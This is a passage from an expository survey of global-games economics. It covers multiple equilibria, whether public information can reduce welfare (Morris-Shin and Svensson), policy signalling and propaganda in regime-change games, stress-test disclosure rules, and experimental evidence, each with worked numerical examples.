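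Conditions on beliefs are not always enough to ensure a single equilibrium. *Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection* (Lukyanov and Yosifov, 2026) adds a large investor who wants a currency peg to survive and can secretly pay to support it. He does so only if he thinks his support could decide whether the peg survives. When small traders are cautious, his support could matter in a wide range of states, so he often defends the peg, which gives the traders good reason to be cautious. When they are bolder, that range narrows and he stops defending, which makes attacking more profitable. The paper gives a computer-assisted proof that one numerical example has exactly three equilibria of the usual threshold kind, although it has no public signal and easily meets the precision condition. The result also holds for nearby parameter values. In the example, an attack costs 92 per cent of the prize,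 and it is unclear how often real markets resemble it.

### What a forecaster can still predict

Even when there are several equilibria, some outcomes remain impossible. Angeletos shows that elimination still works inwards from both ends and stops at the least and the most aggressive equilibrium. He leaves open whether there are also equilibria that don't use a cutoff, but any that exist must lie between these two. A forecaster who sees y can therefore name states in which the regime must fall and states in which it must survive. In the table's stronger case, this forecast is very informative if y is 0.4 or 0.9 and almost useless if y is 0.6.

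Suppose θ is 0.6 and the public signal y has not yet arrived. With α = 10, the regime falls with probability 83 per cent, and whether it does depends on y. With α = 50, there is a 20 per cent chance that y will be low enough to make collapse certain and an 11 per cent chance that it will be high enough to rule collapse out. For values of y in between, either outcome is possible, so the probability of a collapse is between 20 and 89 per cent. A sunspot could produce any figure in that range.

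Policy shifts these limits in the expected direction. If the cost of attacking rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the range becomes 4 to 62 per cent. The higher cost makes the regime safe when y is 0.7 and gives it a chance of surviving when y is 0.4. But the old and new ranges overlap, so predicting that collapses will become rarer requires assuming that people won't switch to a more aggressive equilibrium.

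In *Private sunspots in games of coordinated attack*, Mitkov (2025) replaces the range with a single probability by adding a little noise to the sunspot. Everyone in his model knows the fundamentals. Each person observes the sunspot, such as the mood of the market, with a small private error and attacks if their reading passes some cutoff. A defender, whose actions they can't see, prepares more thoroughly the more likely he thinks an attack is.

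Suppose that attacking costs 0.1 and succeeds if at least half of the people attack, and that the defender's preparations reduce the prize to 0.5 − 0.4q, where q is the probability of an attack. If everyone reads the sunspot perfectly, q can be anything from 0 to 1. If people read it with small private errors, a person at the cutoff has the same uniform belief as in a global game about the share of others who will attack, so she sees an even chance of success. She breaks even only if the prize is 0.2, which means q is 0.75. If q were higher, the prize would be too small for her to attack, and if it were lower, she would strictly prefer to attack. Raising the cost to 0.15 lowers q to 0.5.

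Mitkov's probability changes smoothly with costs and prizes, whereas the outcome of a global game with very small errors jumps at the threshold. This smoothness may suit events that look partly random. His result depends on the defender, whose response to q determines its value. It also applies only if people respond to sunspots. In this example, the equilibrium with q at 75 per cent exists alongside one in which people ignore the sunspot and never attack, and the model gives no probability for which one will occur.

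## Can more public information do harm?

A public signal can leave people worse off even when the game has only one equilibrium. Morris and Shin showed this in the beauty-contest game, where r is the weight each person puts on matching the others. People in this game give the public signal y extra weight, so its error has a large effect on everyone's action at once.

Whether more public information does harm depends on what counts as a loss. In Morris and Shin's model, the part of the payoff that rewards matching others is zero-sum, so one person's gain from guessing the others well is someone else's loss. These gains and losses cancel out across the whole group, leaving only the average squared distance between people's actions and the underlying state, θ, as a loss.

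### One error in every action

In terms of the two errors, η in the public signal and ε in a person's private one, the equilibrium action is

a = θ + (αη + β(1 − r)ε) / (α + β(1 − r)).

The errors are independent and have variances 1/α and 1/β, so the expected squared distance from θ is

loss = (α + β(1 − r)²) / (α + β(1 − r))².

More precise private signals always reduce this loss. If people had no private signals, they would all choose y and lose 1/α, so a more precise public signal would always help too. But when they have both, a small increase in α raises the loss if

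α < (2r − 1)(1 − r)β.

More public information can do harm only if r is above one half. The table shows the case r = 0.75 and β = 1. Its last column gives what the loss would be if people weighted the two signals by their precision alone.

| Public precision α | Weight on y | Loss from the public error | Loss from private errors | Total loss | Loss with precision weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
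| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.125 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

When α = 0.125, the public signal should get a weight of one ninth, but people give it one third, and the loss is a third higher than with no public signal. The signal has to be four times as precise to bring the loss back down to its level without a public signal. The values in the last column fall with every row, so the harm comes from the extra weight and not from the information itself.

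An authority that can choose any precision up to some limit should therefore publish either the best signal it can or nothing. In the example, it should publish nothing if its limit is 0.4 and its best signal if its limit is 0.6. Morris and Shin connect this to the question of when to release provisional statistics. Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures out of concern that noise in the monthly ones was unsettling financial markets.

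The case against publishing is stronger if the authority cares only about the average action, such as total economic activity. Private errors cancel out in a large group, so the error in the public signal causes all of the loss, and any imperfect public signal does harm.

### How bad must the public signal be?

*The Economist* reported the result under the headline "It's not always good to talk". Lars Svensson (2006) disagreed in a comment titled *Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con*. He accepted the model and examined the condition for harm. The product (2r − 1)(1 − r) peaks at one eighth, when r = 0.75. Even then, a more precise public signal helps unless its error has more than eight times the variance of a private signal's. At r = 0.625 or 0.875, the threshold is nearly eleven times.

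Svensson thought this extremely unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on studying the economy than any private agent does. He cited Christina and David Romer's finding that the Federal Reserve's forecasts were more accurate than private ones. He also found that a public signal is better than none whenever α is above (2r − 1)β, which is always true if the signal is as precise as the private ones. A central bank can't eliminate public information, because some always exists. The economy may therefore already be past the range in which more of it does harm.

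Morris, Shin and Hui Tong (2006) accepted both conclusions in their reply. They noted that the precision a public signal needs to be better than no public signal can still be high (0.9β at r = 0.95), and that whether a given signal is precise enough is an empirical question. They then dropped the assumption that errors are independent, because a flawed conventional wisdom could affect everyone's private signal in the same way.

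Their example has two people and sets r to 0.5. The error in each person's private signal is half of a shared error z plus half of a personal error. The central bank has two signals, one with error z and the other with an independent error. The shared, personal and independent errors each have a variance of 1. If the bank publishes the best combination of its two signals, the public error has a variance of 0.5 and people lose 0.389. If it publishes only the signal with the independent error, the variance of the public error doubles to 1, but people's loss falls to 0.347.

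The combined signal does worse because it repeats the conventional wisdom. Like the private signals, it contains half of z, so people can't reduce that error by changing how they weight the signals. This has little to do with coordination, since people who only wanted to estimate θ would also do better with the independent signal, losing 0.333 instead of 0.375. Svensson replied that the bank's first signal would more plausibly contain only half of z, as it would if the bank had averaged private signals. The combination then reduces the loss to 0.20.

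In both Morris and Shin's calculation and Svensson's, the central bank can only release information. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, also let it act on the economy directly, and they report that this considerably strengthens Morris and Shin's conclusion. Svensson's one-eighth rule therefore applies to the original model and doesn't settle whether more public information can do harm in general.

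### Is coordination worth having?

Morris and Shin's result also depends on treating coordination as socially worthless. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2006) compares what people do with what a planner would have them do. The planner can tell each person how to respond to the signals that person receives, but can't pass one person's private signal to another.

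Such a planner faces a trade-off. If people put more weight on y, the public error moves the average action further from θ, increasing what Angeletos and Pavan call volatility. But private errors then matter less, which reduces dispersion, the spread of people's actions around the average. In Morris and Shin's game, equal amounts of volatility and dispersion lower welfare equally, so the planner would weight the signals by precision alone.

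Now suppose that being far from the others is a real loss and not a contest, as it is for colleagues who want to arrive at a meeting at the same time. Each person faces the same incentives as before and responds to y in exactly the same way. But the loss per person is now (1 − r) times the volatility plus the dispersion, which simplifies to

loss = (1 − r) / (α + β(1 − r)).

With r = 0.75 and β = 1, the loss is 1.00 without a public signal, 0.67 at α = 0.125, 0.33 at α = 0.5 and 0.20 at α = 1. The announcement with α = 0.125, which raised the loss by a third in Morris and Shin's game, lowers it by a third here. An observer who saw only how people reacted to the announcement could not tell the two cases apart.

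People can even coordinate too little. Suppose a firm's return on investment is (1 − a)θ + aK, where K is average investment and a is less than one half. Each firm puts a weight of a on matching the others, but ignores the benefit that its own investment brings them. A planner who counted this benefit would use a weight of 2a. If a = 0.4 and the public and private signals are equally precise, firms put 62.5 per cent of their weight on the public signal, while the planner would put 83 per cent on it. In this case, more precise public information always helps.

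The same is true in many Keynesian models of price-setting, where firms want their prices close to other firms' prices. Consumers are worse off when prices differ for no good reason, so society values matching prices more than the firms do. Angeletos and Pavan warn against assuming that coordination is wasteful just because it comes from a market imperfection.

A public signal makes people's estimates more accurate, but it also makes their errors more alike. If people would make the right choices with full information, greater accuracy always helps, so a public signal can do harm only by making errors more alike.

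More accurate information can do harm by itself if people would make the wrong choices even with full information. Suppose an investor who invests k earns θk and pays k²/2, while average investment K costs everyone λθK, where θ is zero on average. The others' investment doesn't change an investor's best choice, so each investor invests her estimate of θ. If these estimates have variance v, she gains v/2 on average from following her own estimate but loses λv from the others' investment. More accurate information raises v, so it makes people worse off on average when λ is more than one half.

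### The source of the business cycle

Central banks publish information about the whole economy, so it matters which of these cases an economy resembles. Angeletos, Iovino and La'O (2011), in *Cycles, Gaps, and the Social Value of Information*, study this in a standard macroeconomic model with flexible prices. Firms and workers decide how much to produce before they know total output. Higher total output raises the demand for each firm's product, so a firm that expects others to produce more will produce more itself. The firms' rule for choosing output therefore has the same form as the rule in the beauty-contest game.

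Welfare is different, however. Writing r again for the strength of complementarity, the loss from uncertainty depends on

volatility of the output gap + dispersion / (1 − r),

where the output gap is the difference between actual output and the best possible output. Apart from a constant factor, these are the weights that apply when people really lose by being apart. Stronger complementarity makes dispersion relatively more costly, and public information reduces dispersion. If changes in technology or tastes drive the business cycle, more precise public information can still make the output gap more volatile, but the benefit from lower dispersion is always larger.

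More information can do harm if the business cycle comes from changes in firms' monopoly power or in labour market distortions. The best level of output doesn't change with these shocks, so when firms know less about them, they react less and output stays closer to that level. Better information also reduces uncertainty, which raises average output that monopoly keeps too low. But Angeletos and colleagues show that the harm outweighs this benefit when the average distortion is small.

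Both kinds of shock occur in practice. When the model's mix of shocks matches an existing estimate for the United States, technology shocks matter enough that more information improves welfare. The paper describes its framework as too stylized for serious quantitative work, so this calculation is suggestive at best.

*Real Rigidity, Nominal Rigidity, and the Social Value of Information* (2016) finds that when prices adjust slowly, the value of information also depends on how monetary policy responds. In *The Return of Greenspan*, Ou, Zhang and Zhang show that more information can reduce welfare when prices are sticky. Noise mutes some harmful fluctuations in their model, but it also makes firms coordinate their prices less efficiently, and monetary policy affects the relative size of these two effects. To judge a disclosure, a central bank therefore needs to consider its subject and the likely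 policy response as well as its precision.

### Telling only part of the audience

If people overreact to an announcement because everyone hears it, one remedy is to let fewer people hear it. Camille Cornand and Frank Heinemann proposed this in 2008, in a version of Morris and Shin's game that Hüning and Meub (2016) describe in *Optimal Public Information Dissemination*. Only a share P of people receive the public signal, and everyone knows how large P is. Those who don't receive it follow their private signals. Those who do receive it give it a weight of

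α / (α + β(1 − rP)).

This is the usual formula with r replaced by rP, because the public signal now helps them predict only a share P of the others. The average loss across both groups is smallest when P = (α + β)/(3rβ), or when everybody hears the signal if that value is above 1. The table again uses r = 0.75 and β = 1.

| Public precision α | Loss if everyone hears | Best share to inform | Loss at that share |
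|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 1.33 | 50% | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 67% | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 89% | 0.67 |

In the first row, telling half the audience is best, and silence (a loss of 1.00) is better than telling everyone. Once α reaches 1.25, it is best to tell everyone. Cornand and Heinemann conclude that an authority should limit the audience and keep the signal as precise as possible. But limiting the audience helps little when the public signal is precise. At α = 1, excluding one person in nine reduces the loss by only about 2 per cent.

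News is also hard to contain. Hüning and Meub add a second period in which people who missed the announcement learn about it from the media or by watching others. The people who heard it first expect this and react even more strongly, so the best initial audience is smaller than in the one-period game. Charging for the information could also limit the audience. Hüning and Meub cite work by Arato and colleagues in which a constant price leaves several equilibria, because people want the information that others have, but a price that rises with demand can lead to a single equilibrium with a limited audience.

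Myatt and Wallace would instead change the announcement's clarity, so that everyone hears it but understands it slightly differently. They assess this in the model of producers on separate islands, where producers choose the wrong output when the local price differs from the price they expect elsewhere. Noisy information alone doesn't cause this difference. If everyone had just one signal, local prices and expectations would move together. They diverge when some signals are much more public than others, because expectations about other islands respond more to the public ones.

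A central bank in this model should therefore aim for an announcement about as public as the information people already have. It should always reveal some of what it knows, but never with perfect clarity. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, joked in 1987 that he had learned to "mumble with great incoherence", and Myatt and Wallace's result gives this some support. But the advice depends on measuring performance by the gap in output rather than the distance from θ.

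### Who still gathers private information?

All these calculations hold the precision of private information fixed. Morris and Shin pointed out that people who rely less on their private signals also have less reason to pay for good ones. The size of this effect follows from their game. If the others rely mostly on y, the average action hardly moves with θ, so a person who wants to match it has less need to know θ herself. Near the equilibrium, the value to her of one more unit of private precision is

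(1 − r)² / (α + β(1 − r))².

With r = 0.75 and β = 1, this value is 1.00 with no public signal, 0.44 at α = 0.125 and 0.04 at α = 1. If she cared only about θ, it would still be 0.25 at α = 1.

Suppose each unit of private precision costs 1. Without a public signal, everyone buys one unit. With a public signal of precision α = 0.125, they buy only half a unit, and the average squared distance of actions from θ rises from 1.00 to 2.50, compared with 1.33 in the first table. At α = 0.2 they buy only 0.2 units, so the public signal is as precise as the private ones, but a small improvement in it would still push actions further from θ. This weakens Svensson's one-eighth rule as a test of how well actions follow the state.

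The people in the example are still better off. Distance from θ has a weight of only 0.25 in their payoffs, so the extra 1.50 lowers each person's payoff by 0.375, while acquiring less information raises it by 0.5. Crowding out is therefore mainly a problem for others who need these people's actions to reflect the state.

A central bank watches markets to learn about the economy. Morris, Shin and Tong worried that the more successfully the bank shapes market beliefs, the more it will see "merely its own reflection" there. With β held at 1, the average action moves one for one with θ without a public signal, but by only 0.2 for each unit of θ if α = 1.

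The same problem affects official statistics, because they measure what people have done. When statistics improve, people rely less on their private information, so their actions, and therefore the next statistics, reflect less of it. Angeletos and colleagues show that, in their model, this effect can't cancel the whole improvement. If public information became worse overall, people would rely more on their private signals again, and the statistics would become more informative. The argument is less secure when people also learn privately by watching their neighbours, because better official statistics can make the neighbours' choices less informative.

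## What changes when the speaker has an interest in the outcome?

In the models so far, public signals came from nature, a market or an authority that chose only how much to reveal. But a central bank defending a currency peg wants traders not to attack it, and it usually knows more than they do about how long it can maintain the peg. When it raises interest rates or borrows reserves, traders also learn something from the decision itself.

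*Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) adds a policy maker with a stake in the outcome to the regime-change game, in which a regime falls if the share of people attacking reaches its strength, θ. The policy maker first sees θ and can pay to raise the cost of attacking above its usual level, c. Each person then sees whether she has done so, receives a private signal of θ and decides whether to attack. Before subtracting the cost of any such defence, the policy maker's payoff is θ minus the size of the attack if the regime survives, and zero if it falls.

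If the policy maker had to set the cost of attacking, c, before learning θ, her choice would reveal nothing about θ. The threshold would still be 1 − c, so raising c from 0.3 to 0.5 would lower it from 0.7 to 0.5. This calculation fails if she chooses after seeing θ, because only some policy makers would then raise c. A very weak one would spend more on the defence than survival is worth to her, while a very strong one faces too small an attack to make the defence worthwhile. Everyone who sees a defence can therefore infer that θ lies between these extremes.

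### Who defends, and what people make of it

Suppose people stay out when they see a defence that costs the policy maker k, and ignore anything cheaper. The weakest policy maker willing to pay has θ = k, since surviving without an attack is worth exactly that to her. The strongest has a θ, call it θ_H, at which the attack she would otherwise face is also k:

Φ((x* − θ_H)/σ) = k,

where x* is the signal below which people attack if they see no defence, and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. A person at x* who sees no defence knows that θ is either below k, where the regime falls, or above θ_H, where it survives. Before she learned that there was no defence, she gave the second case a probability of k and the first a probability of q = Φ((k − x*)/σ). She breaks even when

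q/(q + k) = c.

If c is 0.3, σ is 0.1 and k is 0.2, then x* is about 0.34 and θ_H is about 0.42. Policy makers with θ between 0.20 and 0.42 defend the regime and nobody attacks them, so the regime falls only when θ is below 0.20. Every row of the table is an equilibrium of the same game.

| Cheapest defence that reassures people | Policy maker defends if θ is between | Regime falls below θ = |
|---|---|---|
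| 0.05 | 0.05 and 0.42 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.58 | 0.50 |
| None | never | 0.70 |

The rows differ only in how people interpret a defence. Anyone who sees one in the second row knows that θ is at least 0.20 and that everyone else knows it too, so if the others stay out, she should as well. But if she expected the others to ignore the defence, as in the last row, it would give her no reason to change her behaviour, and the policy maker would have no reason to mount one. In another equilibrium, people would respond to any defence by attacking more, so the policy maker never mounts one. Angeletos and his co-authors call this a policy trap, because the crowd's expectations determine which policy is best for the policy maker. They ask whether an injection of liquidity or a loan from the International Monetary Fund would calm a crisis or draw attention to it,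 and in their model either is possible.

Precise public signals can also bring back several outcomes, but this result has a different source. It requires both many attackers and an informative policy. A single large attacker with a very accurate signal would attack whenever θ was below 1, whatever the policy maker did, so there would be only one outcome. The result survives when each person sees the policy with a private error, so that there is no public information. It also survives when the defence is wasteful and has no effect on the attackers' payoffs, because the defence still conveys information if only some policy makers would choose it.

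The claim that defenders are of middling strength is more fragile, because it depends on survival being worth more to stronger regimes. If survival is worth the same fixed amount to every regime, the regimes that defend are the weakest of those that an attack could bring down, but would not necessarily. The same can happen when the weakest countries would suffer most from a collapse of their currency or banks.

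A forecaster can still make some predictions without knowing how people will interpret a defence. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, in *Coordination and Policy Traps*, an earlier version of the paper, note that collapse never becomes more likely as θ rises, and that the range in which policy makers defend shrinks as private information improves. In the second row of the table, this range falls from 0.22 to about 0.02 if σ falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Angeletos and Pavan (2013), in *Selection-free predictions in global games with endogenous information and multiple equilibria*, derive probabilities that hold for an outside observer whichever equilibrium people play. These become sharper as the errors shrink, but they disappear if people see θ exactly.

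### When a costlier defence helps the strong

Lukyanov (2025), in *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game*, asks which policy makers gain when it takes a costlier defence to reassure people. He assumes that errors in private signals are uniformly distributed, that the cost of a defence rises with the square of its size, and that every value of θ is equally likely at the start. Policy makers who defend always lose, because they bear a higher cost for the same result. Strong ones who don't defend can gain, but only if private signals are noisy enough that the largest possible error exceeds (1 − c)/(2c).

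For example, let c be 0.6 and let errors run up to 0.5 in either direction. Suppose the cost of a convincing defence rises from 0.1 to 0.2. A policy maker with θ = 0.5 defends either way, at twice the cost. One with θ = 0.15 would have survived by defending at the lower cost, but now falls. One with θ = 0.9 defends in neither case, but the attack on her shrinks from 5 per cent of people to nothing. This is because some moderately strong regimes no longer defend at the higher cost, so the absence of a defence is less of a sign that a regime is weak.

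The condition is hard to meet when the cost of attacking, c, is low. With c at 0.3, errors would have to reach 1.17, which is more than the whole range of θ in which coordination matters. So in most settings where c is low and people are reasonably well informed, a costlier defence helps nobody. Lukyanov also argues that a heavy police presence can look like fear and encourage protest. That may well happen, but it doesn't happen in the equilibria he solves. In those, nobody attacks a regime that defends itself, and the harm comes entirely from the cost of the defence.

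### A defence that nobody sees

Keeping a defence secret does not always restore a single outcome, even though people can learn nothing from a defence they can't observe. Lukyanov and Yosifov study a game in which a large investor secretly supports a currency peg, and it can have three equilibria.

In their example, he can offset an attack by 80 per cent of the traders, at a cost of 71 per cent of what the peg's survival is worth to him. He has only a noisy signal of θ. In the equilibrium where traders are most cautious, he steps in if his signal is between about −0.49 and −0.13. In a second equilibrium, he steps in only between −0.24 and −0.16, and in the third he never does. All of these signals suggest that the peg would fall even without an attack, so his intervention has to make up for the peg's own weakness as well as offset the attack.

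This works only if the cost is in an intermediate range. If it is 93 per cent or more of the value of survival, the defender would never pay it, and only the third equilibrium would remain. If it is below about 68 per cent, he would also defend against the bolder traders of that equilibrium, and the construction fails. Lukyanov and Yosifov also cite a model by Ole Jann and Christoph Schottmüller in which the defender can choose any level of secret defence and a large enough crowd leads to a single equilibrium. Hidden support therefore does not necessarily make crises unpredictable.

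### Propaganda that everyone expects

A regime may find it easier to look strong than to defend itself. In Chris Edmond's 2013 model, a regime biases the information that citizens receive. Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025) contrast this model with their own in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*. They write that Edmond's citizens understand that the regime has a motive to mislead them, but the propaganda can still influence them.

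A simple version of the regime-change game shows how this is possible. The regime can secretly raise the average of everyone's private signals, but each unit of exaggeration lowers its payoff by 1. Because that loss is constant and the benefit of exaggerating a little more depends only on how strong the regime already looks, every regime that exaggerates aims for the same apparent strength. With c = 0.3 and σ = 0.1 again, that strength is about 0.60. Regimes between 0.32 and 0.60 all pretend to be at 0.60. Weaker regimes would lose more than they gained by exaggerating, and stronger ones already look strong enough. The regime now falls only if its strength is below 0.32, compared with 0.70 if it could not exaggerate.

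Citizens know how regimes exaggerate, and if every regime exaggerated by the same amount, they would subtract it and the propaganda would fail. But a regime of strength 0.32 exaggerates by 0.28 and one of strength 0.60 doesn't exaggerate at all, so citizens would already need to know the regime's true strength, θ, to subtract the right amount. A citizen whose signal is 0.43, the cutoff for attacking, sees a 30 per cent chance that the regime is too weak to survive, which is just enough to justify attacking. She sees a 60 per cent chance that it is exaggerating and a 10 per cent chance that its strength really is 0.60 or more.

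In this example, the regime does worse against citizens who believe whatever they see. They still think that a regime falls if its strength is below 0.70, so they attack whenever their signal is below 0.75. To be safe, the regime has to make its strength look like 0.92. This is expensive, and the regime falls if its actual strength is below 0.48. Citizens who understand the game realise that a regime would not pay to exaggerate unless it expected to survive. More accurate private signals don't protect them either. If σ falls to 0.01, a small exaggeration moves nearly everyone past the cutoff, and regimes with strength as low as about 0.05 survive.

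Lukyanov and Makhmudova instead assume that citizens take their signals at face value. They add an opposition leader who also knows θ and can push everyone's signals down, and a group of partisans who always attack. The regime and the opposition leader choose their messages without knowing how many partisans there are, but citizens find out before deciding whether to attack. Without propaganda, the threshold is 1 − c plus c times the partisans' share. If c is 0.3, partisans who make up a fifth of the population raise it from 0.70 to 0.76.

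When the regime and the opposition leader can both send messages at a cost that rises with the square of the distortion, neither does so if the regime is very strong or very weak. A regime on the brink of collapse stays quiet because it gains almost nothing by surviving when its strength barely exceeds the attack. The opposition leader does spend on counter-propaganda at that point, because he receives a fixed prize if the regime falls. He spends more when this prize is large relative to the cost of his messages and when citizens' signals are precise, and less when attacking is costly.

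The prediction about the regime is the reverse of the one in the earlier example, where the weakest surviving regime exaggerates the most. The direction therefore depends on details such as which players know how many people will attack. Lukyanov and Makhmudova defend the assumption that citizens are naive as a benchmark, suitable for people too busy or too partisan to discount what they hear, and warn that it may overstate the power of propaganda. The assumption can also understate that power, as the example shows.

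### Choosing the rule before the result

An authority might avoid the problem of its own motives by committing to a disclosure rule before it knows the state. In bank stress tests, the usual example, a regulator calculates how banks would fare in a severe recession and publishes the results under rules it announced beforehand.

Goldstein and Huang (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion in Coordination Games*, study a policy maker who commits to abandon the regime whenever θ is below a threshold. People who see that she has not abandoned it become more optimistic about θ and attack less, so the regime survives more often overall. The commitment works like a pass/fail test that reveals only whether θ is above the threshold.

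Suppose the regime is a bank and an attack is a run by its depositors, with c still at 0.3 and σ at 0.1. Without a test, the bank fails if θ is below 0.70. Suppose the regulator closes the bank if θ is below a threshold and otherwise announces that it passed. If the threshold is above zero, everyone knows after a pass that the bank will survive if nobody runs, so nobody running is an equilibrium. The table also gives the worst equilibrium, in which depositors run as much as they reasonably could.

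| What the regulator announces | Bank fails below θ = (calmest response) | Bank fails below θ = (worst response) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Whether θ is above 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Whether θ is above 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Whether θ is above 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| θ itself | 0 | 1 |

With the line at 0.55, a pass stops all runs, and every bank that would have survived without the test still survives. Before the test, the depositor who was just willing to run had a signal of about 0.75 and saw a 30 per cent chance that θ was below 0.70, where a run would succeed. The pass rules out everything below 0.55, which reduces this chance to 28 per cent, so she stays. The bank can then survive at a slightly lower θ, which gives depositors with slightly lower signals less reason to run, and so on until nobody runs. A line at 0.30 rules out only states that she already considered almost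 impossible, so her chance of success stays at 30 per cent and the process never starts.

Publishing θ itself is the riskiest choice because it makes the state common knowledge, so depositors could run successfully on any bank with θ below 1. A regulator who trusted them to stay calm would publish it anyway, or set the line barely above zero. Inostroza and Pavan (2019) assume that the regulator doesn't trust them to stay calm and judges each rule by the worst response to it. They show that the best rule leads everybody to take the same action. It removes people's doubts about what the others will do but leaves them with different beliefs about the bank's strength. The line at 0.55 does this. After a pass, some depositors still think θ is near 0.55 and others think it is near 0.80, but all of them stay.

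Inostroza and Pavan also find conditions under which a pass/fail test is the best public rule, though the best test can fail one bank while passing a weaker one. A regulator might do better still by telling different investors different things, which Inostroza and Pavan call dividing and conquering the market. *Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation* (2022) likewise finds that a defender gains from sending people different signals. This works partly because not everyone has to be persuaded. If a bank fails only when 60 per cent of depositors run, persuading 41 per cent to stay means the rest cannot bring it down.

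The pass/fail test in the example has two weaknesses. It does less when depositors are already well informed. With σ at 0.01, the line has to be at about 0.68 to prevent every run, so the test saves only banks with θ between 0.68 and 0.70. It also works only if the regulator keeps her word. Suppose she finds that θ is 0.40. If she declares a pass, nobody runs and the bank survives, so she has every reason to declare one. But depositors who expect this learn nothing from a pass, and the threshold goes back to 0.70. Goldstein and Huang's policy maker avoids this temptation because she has committed to giving up the regime automatically. Real regulators can seldom commit so firmly, and would be under great pressure to pass a bank if they believed a good grade could save it.

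### What silence means

Depositors who hear nothing from a regulator will conclude that their bank failed its test if the regulator promised to announce every pass, but will be reassured if it promised to announce every failure. Basak and Zhou (2019), in *Timely Persuasion*, study a "disaster alert", which is triggered on a fixed date if the regime is going to fall regardless of what people do. People can attack at any time before a deadline and can't undo an attack, while waiting slightly lowers their payoff. If the date is early enough, they prefer to wait and don't attack if the alert isn't triggered, so the alert prevents panics.

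Silence reassures people only as far as they believe that an alert would have come if the regime were doomed. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that it is. If they are certain that the authority would announce it, silence reduces their estimate to zero. If they think the authority would miss or conceal half of all such cases, silence reduces the estimate only to 11 per cent. If the authority never promised an alert and would stay quiet in any case, the estimate stays at 20 per cent.

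Silence is harder to interpret when the speaker decides whether to speak after seeing the state of the world. In Lukyanov and Makhmudova's model, a regime says nothing when it is very strong, on the brink of collapse or beyond saving. An outside observer could learn more from the opposition, which is active when the regime is on the brink but quiet in the other two cases. The citizens in the model cannot make this inference because they do not consider who is speaking.

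In the game with a visible defence, weak and strong regimes also both do nothing, and each person uses her private signal to judge which is more likely. In the earlier case where a defence costing 0.20 reassures people, someone with a signal of 0.30 would, from her signal alone, put the chance that θ is below 0.20 and the regime is doomed at 16 per cent. When she sees no defence, this rises to 58 per cent, because she can rule out the middling regimes that would have defended themselves. Someone with a signal of 0.50 who sees no defence still puts it at only about 0.2 per cent.

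But if no defence would reassure people, policy makers never defend, so people learn nothing about θ from the lack of a defence. The regime then falls if θ is below 0.70, and the person with a signal of 0.50 thinks it 98 per cent likely to fall. To interpret a central bank's inaction, she has to know how other people would have reacted to a defence.

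## What do experiments and field data show?

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether people reacted to what an announcement told them or to knowing that everyone else had heard it too, and researchers cannot observe the private signals people already had. In an experiment, the researcher sets the state, θ, hands out the signals and knows how accurate each one is. The clearest evidence on publicity therefore comes from laboratory experiments in which students play for small sums. One case from Argentina partly overcomes the difficulty of interpreting field evidence.

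### Do people use thresholds?

In *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) had subjects play a version of the currency attack. In some sessions everyone saw the state exactly and knew that the others did too, while in others each subject saw only a noisy private signal. Subjects settled on threshold strategies in both cases, although the theory predicts a single threshold only when signals are private.

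Subjects' thresholds were closer to the global-game solution when they had private signals. With common information, thresholds were closer to the payoff-dominant equilibrium, the one best for all players together. In the investment game, where the predicted cutoff is 0.5 but joint investment pays at any θ above 0, this would mean investing at some values of θ below 0.5. The difference was small, and thresholds moved as the theory predicts when payoffs changed.

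When everyone knows θ, the theory allows groups to settle on a wide range of thresholds. But Heinemann and colleagues found that the point at which a group coordinated was about as predictable as with private signals. This result weakens the worry that public information makes crises erratic, at least where people have only the state to coordinate on. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of publicity, because the subjects with common information also had more accurate information.

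The theory is worse at predicting how thresholds respond to the accuracy of private signals. As signal errors vanish, players should settle on the risk-dominant action. Michal Szkup and Isabel Trevino tested this in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games* (2020) and found that greater accuracy moved thresholds in the opposite direction from the one predicted. With very precise signals, behaviour was close to the efficient equilibrium instead of the risk-dominant one. Subjects' reported expectations of each other were too optimistic when signals were precise and too pessimistic when they were imprecise.

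Slow learning could be part of the reason. Suppose everyone in the investment game starts with an optimistic cutoff of 0.1. If private errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, investing loses money on average at signals between 0.10 and 0.21, so players would run into losses fairly often and raise their cutoffs. If the standard deviation is 0.01, investing loses money on average only at signals between 0.10 and 0.12, and a group could play for a long time before anyone received a signal in that range.

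Other experiments have had mixed results. Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter (2007) reported that behaviour converged to the theoretical prediction, and explained this by learning and risk dominance. Anctil and colleagues (2004) found that very precise private signals were not enough to get groups to the efficient equilibrium. People do seem to use thresholds, but it is much less certain that the theory predicts those thresholds correctly.

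Most experiments also can't distinguish the theory from Morris and Shin's rule of thumb, in which a player treats every possible share of others acting as equally likely, because the two give the same prediction in symmetric games with two actions. In *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, Heinemann (2024) separated them by giving the players different payoffs, and the rule predicted individual choices better.

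The unequal investors from the discussion of risk dominance show how the rule and the global game can predict different outcomes. If both invest, one gets 0.8 and the other 0.3. A lone investor gets 1 less than if both had invested. The global game selects joint investment. Under the rule, each gives the other an even chance of investing, so the first expects to gain 0.3 and invests, while the second expects to lose 0.2 and stays out. People who follow the rule would fail to coordinate in some games where the theory predicts success. In Helland and colleagues' (2021) experiment on regime change, models of people who reason only a few steps ahead also often explained behaviour better than the equilibrium did.

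### How much extra weight does a public signal get?

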